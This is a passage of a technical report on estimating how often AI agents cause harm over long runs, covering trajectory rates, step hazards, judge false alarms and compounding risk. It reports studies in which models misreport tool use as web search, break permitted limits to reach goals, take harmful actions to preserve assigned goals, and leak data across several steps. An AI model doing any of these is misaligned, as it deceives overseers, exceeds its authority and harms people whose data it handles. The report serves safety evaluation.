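# Estimating the Probability of Harm over Long Generations and Multi-Step Agent Trajectories

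## What is being estimated, and why step rates are not enough

Safety testing of language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents, includes estimating the probability of harm over long runs. A tester picks a kind of harm, such as private data reaching a stranger, and estimates the fraction of runs that contain it, where a run lasts from the user's first message to the model's last action. That fraction is usually small for a well-trained model, but it matters because companies run these models at enormous volume. It is hard to measure because a long run contains thousands of small choices and depends on files, websites and people outside the model.

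### From tokens to trajectories

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A page of prose takes hundreds of draws. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output every time.

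An agent is a language model that a program has connected to tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then generates either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then. The user's next message restarts the cycle with the earlier history attached.

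An office agent at a company might look through a mailbox, search the customer database, fill in spreadsheets and send email, making 100 tool calls per task. A trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool results and user messages in one run. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" for the same record.) A step is one unit of the trajectory at which the model chooses something. Depending on the study, that may be a token, a response or a tool call; for the office agent it is a tool call. The prefix at a given step is everything in the trajectory before that step.

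Each step normally depends on the whole prefix, because the program feeds the accumulated history back to the model every time. But once a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in. The model then continues from that stand-in, which may omit a warning from an early email.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) formalize the difference between a chatbot answer and an agent run in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. When a model answers one prompt with one response, the episode has a horizon of 1, meaning it ends after that response. An agent acts over many steps and sees only part of the state of the world. Its tool calls can change that state, for example by modifying files or databases, which text alone cannot do, and what the calls return is uncertain.

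### The trajectory rate

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, write out the probability of a whole agent trajectory. Their formula tracks a hidden state of the environment. Summing over that state leaves

$$P(\tau) = P(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t).$$

Here $o_1$ is what the model receives at the start, $h_t$ is the prefix at step $t$, $a_t$ is the model's output at that step, and $\pi$ is the model's distribution over outputs. The term $o_{t+1}$ is the tool result or user reply that comes back. Nothing comes back after the last step, so the final factor is 1. In Liu and colleagues' example of a simulated web shop, the model receives a page, outputs a click on "buy now", and receives the next page.

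Now let $H(\tau)$ equal 1 if the trajectory contains the harm event, the precisely stated condition that makes a trajectory count as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The trajectory rate is

$$R = \Pr_{\tau \sim P}[H(\tau)=1] = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,H(\tau).$$

The trajectory rate is the share of trajectories that would turn out harmful in the long run if the same mix of work kept coming in. The randomness comes from the task, the user (who may phrase a request badly or push back halfway), the environment's responses and the model's own sampling. A model therefore has a trajectory rate only in combination with a stated mix of tasks, users and tools, and with the program around it. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" is a test of the model and that program working together.

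The distinction between these sources of chance matters a great deal in practice, because a tester can rerun the model at will but cannot do the same with the company's customers. It hardly matters in theory, since all of the randomness can be treated as part of the input. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on estimating the chance of rare catastrophes, makes this point about a model's own randomness, which he treats as extra random bits in the input. The same approach would cover random tool results.

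Most safety tests remove much of this variation. A typical test collects one response to each of a few hundred fixed prompts, which replaces the real mix of tasks with someone's selection. There are no tools and no second user message, so the environment drops out of the formula. The only randomness left is in how the model samples its one response to each prompt, and testing at temperature 0 removes that too.

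Recent measurements suggest how much these omissions matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 draws per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The paper also used another model to reword the requests, without any attempt at trickery. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 0.19 under the worst of 25 rewordings. The user's wording, which a fixed list of requests sets in advance, can therefore change the estimated probability by five orders of magnitude.

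Evidence from OpenAI shows that a model's rate of misbehaviour can change greatly when only its surroundings change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user message and let a new model write the next response. Graders then count the misbehaviour. This keeps the real mix of tasks, which is a large improvement on a hand-picked list. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and production set-ups, and calculate that with a perfect match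 the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the main cause was a mismatch in the software they used for sampling.

There is much less evidence about users who react to what the model has done. Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation and acknowledge that it may miss such adaptation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement, which gives some support to simple tests, at least for chat. But the graders in the main study labelled only the last assistant turn, so they would have largely missed harm that builds up over several turns.

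### Token, response and trajectory

"The probability of a harmful output" can mean three different things, so readers have to check which one each paper estimates.

The probability of harm can mean the chance that a model's next token is harmful. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this version in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They consider a single token generated at temperature 0, so all the randomness comes from the input. They call this setting unrealistic because anyone worried about one particular token could filter it out. They write that the harms people do worry about probably involve long generation or interaction with the outside world.

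The probability of harm can also mean the chance of a harmful response to one prompt. Angell and colleagues fix a prompt and estimate how often the model's complete answer to it would be harmful. The randomness then comes only from the model's sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with single tokens, but it draws the same contrast between the two settings, which differ in both where the randomness comes from and what counts as the event.

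Or it can mean the chance of harm anywhere in a trajectory, which is the trajectory rate.

For the office agent, the three soon differ. The next token might be the first piece of an outside email address, which is nearly always innocent because the agent writes to suppliers all day. A whole tool call might send a file named "summary" to such an address, and whether that is a leak depends on what an earlier call put into the file. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a system for blocking dangerous agent actions before they run, distinguishes actions that are immediately hazardous from those that look benign locally but contribute to a hazardous outcome through the accumulated context. It also defines a first hazard step, the earliest step whose action would trigger the concrete harm if executed. We can then define a step hazard as the probability that harm occurs at a given step, given that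 none has occurred before.

Calculating a trajectory rate from response probabilities also requires knowing which situations the trajectories pass through. Suppose the office agent leaks one time in ten when it replies to a long email thread that mixes colleagues with outsiders, and never otherwise, and that 1 tool call in 10,000 happens in that situation. The average hazard per call is then 1 in 100,000. A test on tidy, freshly written prompts would measure a leak rate of zero, and a test on mixed threads alone would measure 10%. Both results would be correct for the prompts tested, but neither is the number the company needs.

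Most published estimators of rare harms deal with tokens or single responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, survey the field and find that methods typically restrict the event to specific features of the output, hold the prompt fixed, or need access to the model's internals. Their own method lifts these restrictions but still scores one response per prompt. They caution that its probabilities are reference measures under an artificial mix of prompts, not estimates of how often something happens in deployment. Angell and colleagues kept to single-turn queries because of limited computing power. They give a formula for multi-turn conversations that relies on a simulated user, but leave it as future work.

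Researchers measure harm over whole trajectories when harm is common. In one setting of *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), 76.8% of trajectories ended in either a harmful action or a refusal, and 59.0% of those were harmful, or 45.3% of all trajectories. Counting harmful trajectories is enough to estimate a rate that high. Estimation becomes difficult when harm is both rare and spread over long trajectories.

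### One leak a day

Developers need the trajectory rate when they decide whether to release a model. Williams and colleagues present their estimates as an input to that decision, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has already used insights from the method in deployment decisions. Small rates matter because people use these models so much. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, for this reason, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of a harmful answer, which yield on average one harmful answer a day.

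The probability of harm also matters in some theoretical proposals for safe optimisation, which keep a powerful system close to a trusted distribution over behaviour, called the base distribution. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the base distribution instead of taking the single best option. Anyone who proposes a language model as the base distribution is claiming that it rarely does harm, and if the model will act as an agent, that claim has to hold for entire trajectories.

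For the office agent, let the harm event be that customer records reach a recipient outside the company. Leaks of this kind are a standard worry. Williams and colleagues name the leaking of sensitive information as a harm that could occur during the evaluation itself, if testers let an unreleased agent loose on live systems. Suppose the step hazard is 1 in 100,000 at each of the 100 tool calls, independently of everything that came before. The chance that a task contains a leak is then

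$$1-(1-0.00001)^{100} \approx 0.0009995,$$

or about 1 task in 1,000. If the company runs 1,000 tasks a day, it should expect about one leak a day. (That is an average. Under the same assumptions about 63% of days would see at least one leak, and the rest none.)

This agent seems very safe if we look at one step at a time. A tester who tries 10,000 separate tool calls has about a nine in ten chance of seeing no leak. OpenAI says that its simulation method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If every tool call carried a hazard of exactly that size, the agent would still cause a leak every two days.

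The calculation is easy, but nearly everything in it is open to doubt. It assumes that the hazard is the same at every call, although an agent that has just opened the customer table is presumably more likely to leak it than one that is booking a meeting room. It also assumes that somebody has measured a hazard of 1 in 100,000 in the situations the agent actually meets, and that whoever counts the leaks can recognise one. An error in the hazard changes the result almost proportionally, so if the true figure were 21 times the estimate, as with calculator hacking, the company would have about 21 leaks a day. The rest of this report examines whether anyone can rely on this calculation, and what to use where they cannot.

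## Deciding what counts as harm, and per what unit

The judge is the person, program or model that counts the office agent's leaks. It needs a definition of the harm event that is exact enough to apply to a complete trajectory. "The agent leaks data" is too vague, because testers would disagree about whether to count a case where the agent emails the customer table to a stranger and the company's mail filter stops the message. If the filter works well, blocked attempts could easily outnumber completed leaks.

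### Writing down the event

Published benchmarks differ in how they count blocked or failed actions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks, each with a written limit on what the agent may touch. In every task, the agent could reach its goal, a hidden code, only by breaking the limit. A trajectory counts as a violation if at least one tool call crosses the limit, even if the call returns an error. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only executed actions, not blocked ones. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* labels each trajectory by how it ends, so if the simulator rejects a harmful call and the model then refuses, the run is labeled a refusal, whereas it would be a violation under the ScopeBench rule.

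Counting attempts makes sense for someone studying what the model tends to do, and counting completed acts for someone estimating damage. The company with the office agent probably wants to count completed leaks, but recording the blocked ones separately would be wise, since they indicate what would happen if the mail filter failed.

Permission is harder to write down because it can depend on facts the agent learns during the task. For example, an outside auditor may be entitled to the customer records, but the agent may learn this only from an email it opens halfway through. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) has 4,000 tasks built around this problem, and its judges inspect the complete trajectory and the resulting state. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to coding agents and notes that a database reset can be routine in development but catastrophic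 in production.

Caldwell and colleagues specify what the agent is permitted to do in a rubric for each task, which the judge reads and the agent does not. The rubric lists forbidden systems, identities and operations, and the exceptions. In a help-desk task, for instance, the agent may try to open a restricted ticket from its own account, because the client asked for that access test, but it may not reassign the ticket to itself. Without a written rule, two careful graders could label the same run differently.

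Annotators also have to decide when the harm happened. The annotation instructions in *StepSafe* (2026) distinguish the earliest action that reveals preparation, the action that crosses the safety boundary, and the action that does the irreversible damage. For a leak, these might be collecting records the task does not need, attaching them to an outside email, and sending it. The choice affects the step hazard because it moves the harm to a different step, but it does not affect the trajectory rate if every run that starts this way ends in a leak.

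### One act, many small acts, or a combination

Deleting a production database takes one command, so a judge who sees the command and knows which database it affected can label the whole trajectory from that step alone.

Other harms build up over time. An office agent that includes two customers' details in each weekly report to a supplier does little damage in any one week, but after a year the supplier has about a hundred customers' details. To count this as a harm event, someone has to choose a threshold (say, 50 customers) and a period over which to count. If each report is a separate task, no single trajectory contains the harm, so the tester has to treat the whole year as one trajectory. Yes/no labels suit this kind of harm poorly, and Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels discard the number, duration, reversibility and severity of violations.

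Some harms consist of acts that would each be acceptable alone. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) gives the example of a destructive instruction to a terminal agent, spread over three turns. Such harm can also be unintended. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, describe an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Reading files and sending email are each fine, but together they leak data. *SAFETYDRIFT* defines safety drift as a run in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the run as a whole violates a safety property.

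They wrote 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories, and ran Claude Sonnet on most of them between five and ten times in a simulated environment. This produced 357 traces with 2,947 steps in total, where a step is one action and its result. Each step's label depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules map each combination to one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. Fixed rules labelled 85% of steps, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest.

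Dhodapkar and Pishori then fitted a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current level. The 285 training traces gave these probabilities for a single step:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
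| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

If $\mathbf{P}$ is this table as a matrix, the chance of going from level $i$ to a violation within $h$ steps is the entry of $\mathbf{P}^h$ in row $i$ and the last column. Within five steps, that chance is 46.3% from mild and 29.5% from critical. It is higher from mild, even though mild is less severe, because the table pools tasks with very different violation rates. Mild steps came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, in which all 100 traces ended in a violation, compared with 80 of 100 in data handling, 4 of 90 in system administration and 2 of 67 in debugging.

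Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This follows from their model having no state for finishing the task. They caution that in practice agents complete their tasks and stop, and 171 of the 357 traces in the data finished without a violation.

The labels are a bigger worry because they depend on which tools the agent used and how sensitive its files were, not on what the email said. An agent that removes every personal detail before sending an email still counts as a violator, and Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. The labels also ignore the order of events. Under the labeling rules, an agent that emails a supplier about lunch, then reads customer records, then permanently deletes a file has committed a violation, although it sent no customer data to anyone. The 100% rate for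 communication tasks is therefore based on a rough proxy for leaking, and nobody knows how many of those traces contained a leak.

### Judging steps and judging whole runs

A judge who looks at one step at a time will often miss harm that arises from several steps together. On 72 held-out traces, Dhodapkar and Pishori asked Claude Haiku to judge each action without seeing earlier ones. It caught 52.6% of the violating traces and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe ones. Adding the three most recent actions to the prompt raised those figures to 57.9% and 47.1%, so the extra context mostly made the judge flag more traces, safe or not. A monitor built on the Markov chain, with separate probabilities for each task category, caught 94.7% with false alarms on 11.8%, and on average flagged a trace 3.7 steps before the violation. But the comparison favors the monitor. The monitor tracks risk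 with much the same rules that produced the labels, so a language model that correctly passed a harmless email would be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori also did not test a judge that reads the complete trace.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports similar evidence from a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the agent's automatic quality gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Many of the defects existed only in the relation between turns. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The model that scored the conversations often detected faults, but the scoring form had no category for faulty confirmations or carts. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model wrote 114 notes about such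 faults, and 113 of them ended up under "brand voice". The gate that could block a release did not use the scores. A better scoring model would not have helped much, because the problem was how the company had specified what to look for.

Caldwell and colleagues let their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, search the entire trajectory and retrieve individual calls. A plain program checked whether the agent had submitted the hidden code and proved 227 violations in 1,440 trajectories. The judge flagged 331 more, including 46 in which the agent obtained the code by a forbidden route but did not submit it. The judge must cite the offending call to report a violation, which is a sensible safeguard because *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that its own judge had reported actions that never happened.

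It is easier to tell that a run went wrong than to find the step where it did. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 mostly synthetic trajectories, averaging 24 steps, in which no attacker is involved and any failure is the agent's own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at telling risky runs from safe ones, with an F1 score of 80.3 out of 100, averaged over the two classes. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct. The strictest measure of locating the risky steps, Strict-F1, counts an answer as correct only if it is within three steps of the marked one and gives the right failure type out of twelve. The best model on this measure, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 36.7, while trained people scored 73.2. The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, so current models may do better.

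Much of that shortfall comes from naming the failure type. When the type is ignored, Opus scores 58.0 and people score 89.6, although a seven-step window in a 24-step run is generous. But detection is weaker than it looks. Three-quarters of the synthetic trajectories are risky, and Sonnet's published scores imply that it flagged 33 of the 136 safe ones (24%) as risky. Wang and colleagues also kept only trajectories that all three annotators accepted, which presumably removed the hardest cases. When they cut the risky runs off just after the first risky action, the best detection score fell to 64.4.

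A model that judges whole trajectories well does not necessarily judge single steps well, or vice versa. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the same safety models on both tasks. AgentDoG averaged 74.1% accuracy on whole trajectories and 52.5% on single steps, while TS-Guard averaged 71.5% and 84.0%. The two tests use different datasets, which may explain part of the difference. A judge that gives one verdict per run is enough for estimating the trajectory rate. Estimating step hazards requires knowing where the harm first occurred, and current evidence for automatic judges is much less encouraging on that task.

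Human labels are also imperfect. Five experts labelled 100 of the ScopeBench trajectories and all agreed on 68. When two annotators independently read 80 of the food-ordering conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed.

### Per call, per task, per hour

The office agent leaks once per 100,000 tool calls, about once per 1,000 tasks, about once per 100 working sessions if an employee gives it ten tasks per session, and once a day across the company. These rates all describe the same behaviour, but the agent sounds much safer in a safety report that gives only the rate per tool call than in one that gives only the daily rate.

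Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. A model that needs 200 calls per task, with half the hazard per call, looks twice as safe per call as the office agent but leaks just as often per task. Rates per hour can make an agent look worse even when it handles each task as before. If the agent becomes twice as fast and the company gives it twice the work, its hourly rate doubles. The rate per task is usually the most useful for a release decision, because a company can forecast the number of tasks. Published figures often use other units (OpenAI's are per 100,000 responses), and converting them to rates per task requires knowing how many responses a task takes and whether harmful ones cluster in the same runs.

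In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, the violation rate depends heavily on the unit. Violations occurred in 186 of 357 traces, or 52%, but dividing 186 by all 2,947 steps gives 6.3%. They also report that 15.1% of steps in a subset of 182 traces reached the violated level. This figure is probably higher because a trace stays at that level once it gets there. It is a poor estimate of the step hazard, which excludes every step after the first violation.

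The denominator can also weight some events more than others. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) measure the share of views that go to forbidden content, rather than the share of posts, because a post can have anywhere from no viewers to millions. One could similarly weight an agent's leaks by the number of customers affected.

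The estimate also depends on which runs are excluded. When harms are rare, the treatment of unresolved cases can affect the rate more than everything else in the calculation. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* excludes runs that have an unresolved judgment and no known violation. Suppose 1,000 runs include 10 known violations and 200 such unresolved cases. The rate is 1.25% if the unresolved cases are excluded, 1% if they were all harmless, and 21% if they were all harmful.

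Runs in which the dangerous choice never arises raise a related problem. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, the model must either do something harmful to preserve an assigned goal or refuse and lose it. The study calls a trajectory resolved if it ends in one or the other, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) = \Pr(\text{resolved}) \times \Pr(\text{harmful}\mid\text{resolved}).$$

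The 45.3% rate mentioned earlier came from a version in which the relevant emails were already open and a note described the harmful action as the only way to save the goal. Without the note, the rate was $0.585 \times 0.434 \approx 0.254$. When there was no note and the model had to find the emails itself, the rate was $0.158 \times 0.176 \approx 0.028$.

Of the runs behind the 2.8% figure, 84% ended in neither a harmful act nor a refusal, so the low rate doesn't show that the model usually refused. When it did resolve the conflict, it chose harm 17.6% of the time. A model that was better at searching a mailbox, but no better behaved, could have a much higher rate than 2.8%. That rate would not necessarily reach 17.6%, because the conflicts this model resolved may differ from the rest, and it never resolved 25 of the 94 it faced in any run. Some unresolved runs also deserve credit, since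 the label covers escalating the matter or taking a harmless alternative. The study tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a human labeller agreed with the automatic judge on 25 of 30 trajectories.

ScopeBench has the same pattern. Trinity Large Thinking had the fewest violations, breaking the limits in 13.3% of runs, but it completed only 12.2% of the tasks even with no limits in place. Its low violation rate may be due as much to limited ability as to a tendency to stay within the limits.

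### When most of the alarms are false

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 trajectory in 100,000, and a judge catches every case but also flags 1 harmless trajectory in 1,000. This judge would be far better than any described above. In a million trajectories there would be 10 real harms and about 1,000 false alarms, so 99% of the flags would be false, and the flagged rate would be about 100 times the true rate.

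Missed cases distort the estimate much less than false alarms do. A judge that misses half the harms can at worst halve the estimate, whereas false alarms can inflate it by a factor that grows without limit as the harm gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling model mainly to reduce false alarms. They calculate that when the true rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, about half of all flags are wrong.

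If the judge's error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $R$ be the true rate, $m$ the fraction of trajectories the judge flags, $s$ the sensitivity (the fraction of harmful trajectories it flags) and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

$$m = sR + f(1-R), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, $m$ is 0.00100999, and the formula returns exactly 1 in 100,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for language-model judges. The correction requires $s$ and $f$ to differ, because a judge that flags harmful and harmless runs equally often provides no information.

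The correction also fails when the judge flags fewer trajectories than its false-alarm rate predicts. The formula then gives a negative rate, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces with zero. In ScopeBench, the judge flagged 9.3% of the Trinity trajectories that the program had not already proved to be violations, but its estimated false-alarm rate was 9.5%, so the correction reduced the judge's contribution to zero. The food-ordering gate is the extreme case because it flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the 23 defects it missed.

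The bigger practical difficulty is that nobody knows $f$ exactly, and it varies with the material. The ScopeBench judge had a false-alarm rate of 34.6% on the first sample that experts labelled and 9.5% on the second, which came from the benchmark's own runs. Caldwell and colleagues used the second figure. Had they used the first, the correction would have reduced the judge's contribution to zero for six of the eight models. The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the flags. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1 tool call in 1,000 will wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless 100-call tasks.

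Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, assuming independent estimates of the two error rates:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat m) + R^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat s) + (1-R)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}{(s-f)^2}.$$

When $R$ is tiny, the sensitivity term almost vanishes and the uncertainty about $f$ has its full weight. Suppose the tester estimates a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 by checking 10,000 harmless trajectories. The standard error is about 0.0003, some 30 times the harm rate in the example. Reducing it to the size of the harm rate would take about 10 million checked trajectories. A tester who could check that many by hand would find around 100 real harms and would not need the judge. Even if $f$ were known exactly, the number of false alarms in a million trajectories would have a standard deviation of about 32, which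 is more than the 10 real harms.

It is more practical to have people read everything the judge flags. In the example, that means reading about 1,010 trajectories out of a million, which is tedious but possible. This removes the false alarms, apart from the readers' own mistakes, and leaves a count of confirmed harms. It cannot reveal what the judge missed. In the ScopeBench audit, the expert found no violations in 50 trajectories that the judge had passed. That is reassuring when a third of runs contain violations. But if harm occurred once in 100,000 runs and the judge missed every case, a sample of 50 would almost certainly still contain none.

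## How step risks add up when later steps depend on earlier ones

Even with a perfect judge, the office agent's estimated rate of one leak per 1,000 tasks is based on the assumption that every tool call is equally risky. But the agent works from its own earlier summaries, edits and mistakes, so the risk can change from call to call. Probability theory can handle this dependence exactly, but it is hard to measure each step's risk in the situations that earlier steps lead to.

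### An exact formula and two limits

Number the tool calls in a task from 1 to $T$, and treat a run that stops early as carrying no risk at the calls it never makes. Write $\lambda_t$ for the step hazard at call $t$, the probability of a leak there given that none has happened yet. A run is still clean after call $t$ if it was clean after call $t-1$ and then avoids a leak at call $t$, so

$$\Pr(\text{clean after } t) = \Pr(\text{clean after } t-1)\times(1-\lambda_t).$$

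Applying this to every call in turn, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the trajectory rate:

$$R = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t).$$

Nothing in the derivation requires the calls to be independent, because any dependence is already inside $\lambda_t$. If $q(h_t)$ is the probability of a leak at call $t$ after one particular prefix $h_t$, then

$$\lambda_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,q(h_t)\mid \text{no leak before } t\,\right].$$

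This average weights each prefix by how often the agent itself produces it, and excludes runs that have already leaked.

If the hazard is the same number $p$ at every call, the formula becomes $1-(1-p)^T$, which is where the 1 in 1,000 came from. This requires only that the average risk over clean prefixes is $p$ at every call, so the risk can differ greatly from one prefix to another. If the hazard varies but never falls below some $p_{\min}$, the rate is at least $1-(1-p_{\min})^T$, as Li, Li and colleagues point out in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on keeping models safe over many turns of conversation.

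Testers often know a slightly different quantity, the share $p_t$ of all runs that leak at call $t$, including runs that had leaked before. Two limits then hold under any dependence whatever:

$$\max_t\, p_t \;\le\; R \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

Every run that leaks at call 7 counts toward $R$, so $R$ is at least $p_7$, and likewise at least every other $p_t$. Every leaking run leaks at one or more calls, so the sum of the $p_t$ counts it at least once, and $R$ cannot exceed that sum. This upper limit is called the union bound.

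With 100 calls at 1 in 100,000 each, the fraction of runs with at least one leak is 1 in 100,000 if the same runs leak at every call, and 1 in 1,000 if no run leaks twice. The independent calculation gave 0.0009995, which is almost at the top of that range. When the harm is this rare and the $p_t$ are right, correlation between failures can therefore raise the rate by no more than 1 part in 2,000, though it can lower it about a hundredfold. The estimate can be far too low only if the $p_t$ themselves are wrong.

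### Risk concentrated in a few tasks

Suppose that 1 task in 10,000 involves a corrupted mailing list, which gives every call in that task a 10% risk of a leak, and that all other tasks are safe. The average risk per call is still 1 in 100,000. But a task with the bad list will almost certainly leak at least once in its 100 calls, since $1-0.9^{100}\approx 0.99997$, so the trajectory rate is about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate calculated by assuming independence. At 1,000 tasks a day, the company should expect one leaking task every ten days, with about ten leaks in it. The expected number of leaks is unchanged, so the expected harm is lower only if later leaks from a task do less damage than the first.

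The exact formula gives the same answer, with a hazard that falls from call to call. Tasks with the bad list soon leak, so the tasks that have not yet leaked are safer on average. By the tenth call the hazard is down to about 1 in 260,000. The risk within each task never changes, but a tester who plotted the hazard might conclude that the agent becomes more careful as it works.

Leaks are also easier to miss when they are concentrated in a few tasks. Checking 10,000 calls, each from a different task, gives about a 10% chance of seeing a leak, but checking 10,000 calls from 100 complete tasks gives about a 1% chance. Real risks can be at least this uneven, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded requests.

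### Risk that feeds on history

Now suppose the agent can create the danger itself. It starts each task in a normal state, where the hazard is 1 in a million per call. After each call, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a bad state, for example by recording a supplier's address as a colleague's. It never corrects the mistake, so the hazard stays at 1% per call for the rest of the task.

A tester who tries the agent on fresh contexts will measure a hazard of 1 in a million and predict leaks in 1 out of 10,000 tasks of 100 calls. The true rate is about 3.5%, some 350 times higher. Ignoring the tiny normal hazard, and writing $k$ for the call after which the slip happens, the calculation is

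$$R \approx \sum_{k=1}^{99} 0.001\times 0.999^{\,k-1}\left(1-0.99^{\,100-k}\right)\approx 0.035.$$

About 9% of runs slip before the last call, but many of them slip too late for a leak to follow. The chance of a leak at each step, given none so far, rises through the run as more of the leak-free prefixes contain the wrong address.

| | Hazard at call 1 | Hazard at call 10 | Hazard at call 100 | Trajectory rate |
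|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk at every call | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk in a few tasks | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 3.4 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk that feeds on history | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,500 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 28 |

The tester measured the fresh-context hazard correctly, but fresh contexts never contain the wrong address. Transcripts from a careful human assistant, or from another model that makes different slips, wouldn't contain it either. Replaying a million such transcripts, and asking the agent for only the next call each time, would make the estimate of 1 in a million more precise but bring it no closer to 3.5%. OpenAI's deployment simulation has this weakness in principle, because an older model wrote the earlier turns, though the company's early multi-turn tests suggest that it matters little in ordinary chat. But an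 agent that makes 100 tool calls between user messages has far more opportunity to act on its own slips.

The union bound still holds here, provided the probabilities come from the agent's own runs. If the agent kept working after each leak, about 1 call in 2,100 would leak on average. Over 100 calls, this gives an upper bound of 4.8%, compared with the true probability of 3.5%. The fresh-context hazards add up to only 0.01%, which is too low to be an upper bound.

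Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for safety training on single responses. Two models can score identically on a fixed set of prompts and responses, yet their expected number of unsafe turns over a conversation of $T$ turns can differ by $T$, the largest difference possible. Predicting unsafe turns in deployment from test scores therefore requires a further assumption about how the test prompts relate to the conversation histories in deployment.

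### When errors grow with the square of the horizon

Robotics researchers studied this problem well before tool-using language models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to predict what an expert would do in each recorded situation, such as how a person would steer a car. Training a language model to predict the next token of human text is a form of imitation learning. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's errors can compound, because its own actions determine which situations it faces next.

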